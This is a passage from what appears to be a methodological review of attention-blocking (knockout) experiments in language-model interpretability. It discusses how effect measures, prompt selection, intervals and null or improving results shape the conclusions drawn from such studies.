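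The researchers added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every function token, in all heads and layers, before the softmax. At the highest setting, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but that experiment used only two random seeds.

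They conclude that function tokens help through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive. The experiment shows that more attention need not improve predictions, but a model may already read all it needs from a token, so the existing attention could still be necessary. A knockout would test that directly. The researchers checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the results at longer distances are harder to interpret.

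The paper also tests whether models whose attention falls off faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each prompt gave four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention fell more slowly in OPT than in LLaMA, so this comparison matches what the decline in attention would predict, although the paper presents it as the opposite.

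The results within each model are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, attention fell, yet OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% to 84.0% and LLaMA's from 35.5% to 58.5%. The spacing between the facts also changed, which may explain some of the rise.

### Four measures of the same change

Researchers measure the effect of a knockout in several ways, and the choice can change the conclusion. Suppose a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", and its most likely wrong answer is "Google". The table gives invented numbers for three different knockouts. "Other words" covers thousands of words, each with a small probability.

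| | Normal run | Block A | Block B | Block C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability of "Apple" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| probability of "Google" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| probability of other words | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| relative change in probability | – | −50% | −33% | −10% |
| change in log-probability | – | −0.69 | −0.41 | −0.11 |
| change in logit difference | – | 0 | −1.91 | +1.50 |
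| answer correct? | yes | yes | no | yes |

The logit difference is the score of "Apple" minus the score of "Google", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Block A lowers the probability of "Apple" the most but leaves the logit difference unchanged, because it lowers both companies' probabilities by the same factor. It may have removed the information that the answer should be a company. Block B is the only one that changes accuracy, because it makes the model prefer the wrong company. Block C makes "Apple" slightly less likely and "Google" much less likely, so it looks harmful by probability but helpful by logit difference.

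For a single prompt, relative probability and log-probability always rank blocks in the same order, but their averages over several prompts can rank blocks differently because log-probability gives much more weight to a few severe failures. If a block halves the probability on two prompts, the average change is −50% in relative probability and −0.69 in log-probability. If it reduces the probability by 99% on one prompt and leaves the other unchanged, the average changes are −49.5% and −2.30.

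*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* divides the change in average log-probability by the absolute value of the average log-probability in the normal run. This magnifies changes on prompts where the probability was high in the normal run. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.8 counts as −112%, while a proportionally similar fall from 0.1 to 0.089 counts as −5%.

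Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and trust the logit difference most, because components of a transformer add to logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is coarser still, since it can miss an important contribution that doesn't change the top answer, or make a small one that does look like the whole effect.

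Different effect measures also give different results in real experiments. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. A ratio of how strongly the effect concentrated on the subject's last token was 4.33 when measured with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. In the function-token study, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries changed LLaMA-3.2-3B's probabilities by only about 0.00001, but moved the target word up about 3,300 places in the ranking at a distance of 50 tokens.

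A logit difference also depends on which answers the researcher compares. *How Language Models Process Negation* checked this by replacing its chosen pair of answers with two arbitrary tokens for each item, 500 times per model. None of these random versions showed as strong a response to negation as the chosen answers.

### Choosing and counting prompts

Many studies, including Geva et al., test only prompts that the model answers correctly. This ensures there is a correct answer for the knockout to disrupt, and it keeps relative changes stable. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the relative change is +900%, and a few such prompts can dominate an average.

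Testing only prompts that the model answers correctly also makes general damage look like a loss of information. The right answer already ranks first on these prompts, so a random disturbance is more likely to lower its probability than to raise it. The same disturbance might help on prompts that the model gets wrong. This selection also hides attention edges that push the model toward wrong answers, and it can't show whether the model uses the same route when it fails.

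Huynh and colleagues tested questions that the model got right despite distracting images and questions that it got wrong because of them. But they left out the roughly 2,600 of their 9,052 questions that the model got wrong without any distractors, so the experiment can't show how the same blocks would affect questions the model finds hard for other reasons.

Intervals show how much a result might change with other prompts of the same kind. In Laya, the 95% interval for accuracy on the original names ran from 86.6 to 93.1% without the block and from 86.2 to 92.8% with it. Both runs used the same questions, so Khan and colleagues also calculated an interval for the difference in accuracy, which ran from −2.2 to +1.6 points. This interval is narrower because variation in question difficulty largely cancels out, and it gives a much better idea of how small any loss of accuracy from the block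 is likely to be.

Prompts that share material should not count as fully independent. Floro and Benedetto averaged their results for each of 66 cultural items before testing significance, so that versions of the same question weren't counted as separate observations.

An effect can vary widely between datasets even when the interval around its pooled estimate is narrow. When Huynh and colleagues blocked attention between images, this repaired 10% of the errors across five pooled benchmarks, with an interval of 9 to 12%, but between 4% and 53% on individual benchmarks. Blocking attention from text to the distractors had a more consistent effect, repairing between 44% and 54% on individual benchmarks.

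Held-out prompts guard against mistaking chance for a real effect when a researcher picks the largest of many results. If a researcher tests 40 independent blocks that have no real effect, and chance moves each result by about 2 points, the largest drop will typically be about 4 points. Reported alone, that drop will look like a discovery, but it should disappear on new prompts. Laya's effect persisted on sets of options that Khan and colleagues hadn't used to select components. The block reduced the rate of following the name there by 55.6 points, with an interval of 48.1 to 63.1.

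### When blocking changes nothing

If blocking an edge has no measurable effect, the model may not need that edge. But the information may also have reached the target by another route, or a backup component may have supplied it. The source's content may also have been too similar to that of the other positions for its loss to matter. Before choosing between these explanations, the researcher should run the same code on an edge known to matter, to confirm that the experiment can detect an effect.

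Opposite effects can also cancel out. Wahba and colleagues point out that a head may read evidence for a word from the object and evidence against it from the background. Blocking the whole image removes both, so the net effect may be close to zero even though the head uses the image heavily. Blocking smaller groups of tokens can reveal the separate effects. Averaging over conditions can hide effects in the same way. In OPT-1.3B, the gains at short distances and the losses at long ones left a total effect of about zero.

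Accuracy is a poor basis for a null result because it ignores changes in confidence. On Laya's swapped questions, the name already led the correct description by a median of 12.2 logits, and blocking attention from the markers to the descriptions raised this lead to 23.0. This increase could not change the answer on most questions because the model was already following the name.

Finding no significant effect on a small set of prompts does not rule out a sizeable effect. If a block changes none of 40 answers, the share of answers it changes in general could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. With 320 unchanged answers, that limit falls to about 1%.

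### When blocking improves the output

A knockout can improve an answer by removing misleading information, most clearly with the distractor images but also with late attention in the negation study. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently make performance worse, so disrupting them helps. These heads make it harder to find the parts of a model responsible for a task, because a researcher who finds only half of the helpful parts and leaves out all the harmful ones may seem to have explained the model's full performance.

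Redistributed attention can also improve the answer. If the blocked position was an attention sink, its weight may move to a token that supports the right answer. The answer then improves only because that token contributes more to the head's output. Setting the blocked position's value vector to zero, instead of blocking attention to it, can help separate this effect from the removal of misleading content, because it removes any such content without increasing attention to other tokens.

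Blocking attention can improve the logit difference even when it makes the model worse at the task. For example, if a model prefers the wrong answer by 3 logits, any block that makes its predictions more uniform will shrink that gap. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the log-probability of each answer separately. If the right answer has become no more likely, the gap shrank only because the wrong answer became less likely.

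The choice of prompts also matters, because some questions that the model got wrong will be borderline, and almost any disturbance can tip a few of them to the right answer. A researcher should compare the number of errors the block corrects with the number that control blocks correct on the same questions, and also count how many right answers the block makes wrong. When Huynh and colleagues blocked text positions from attending to the distractors, the block passed both tests, correcting far more errors in the middle layers than in the late ones and making few right answers wrong.
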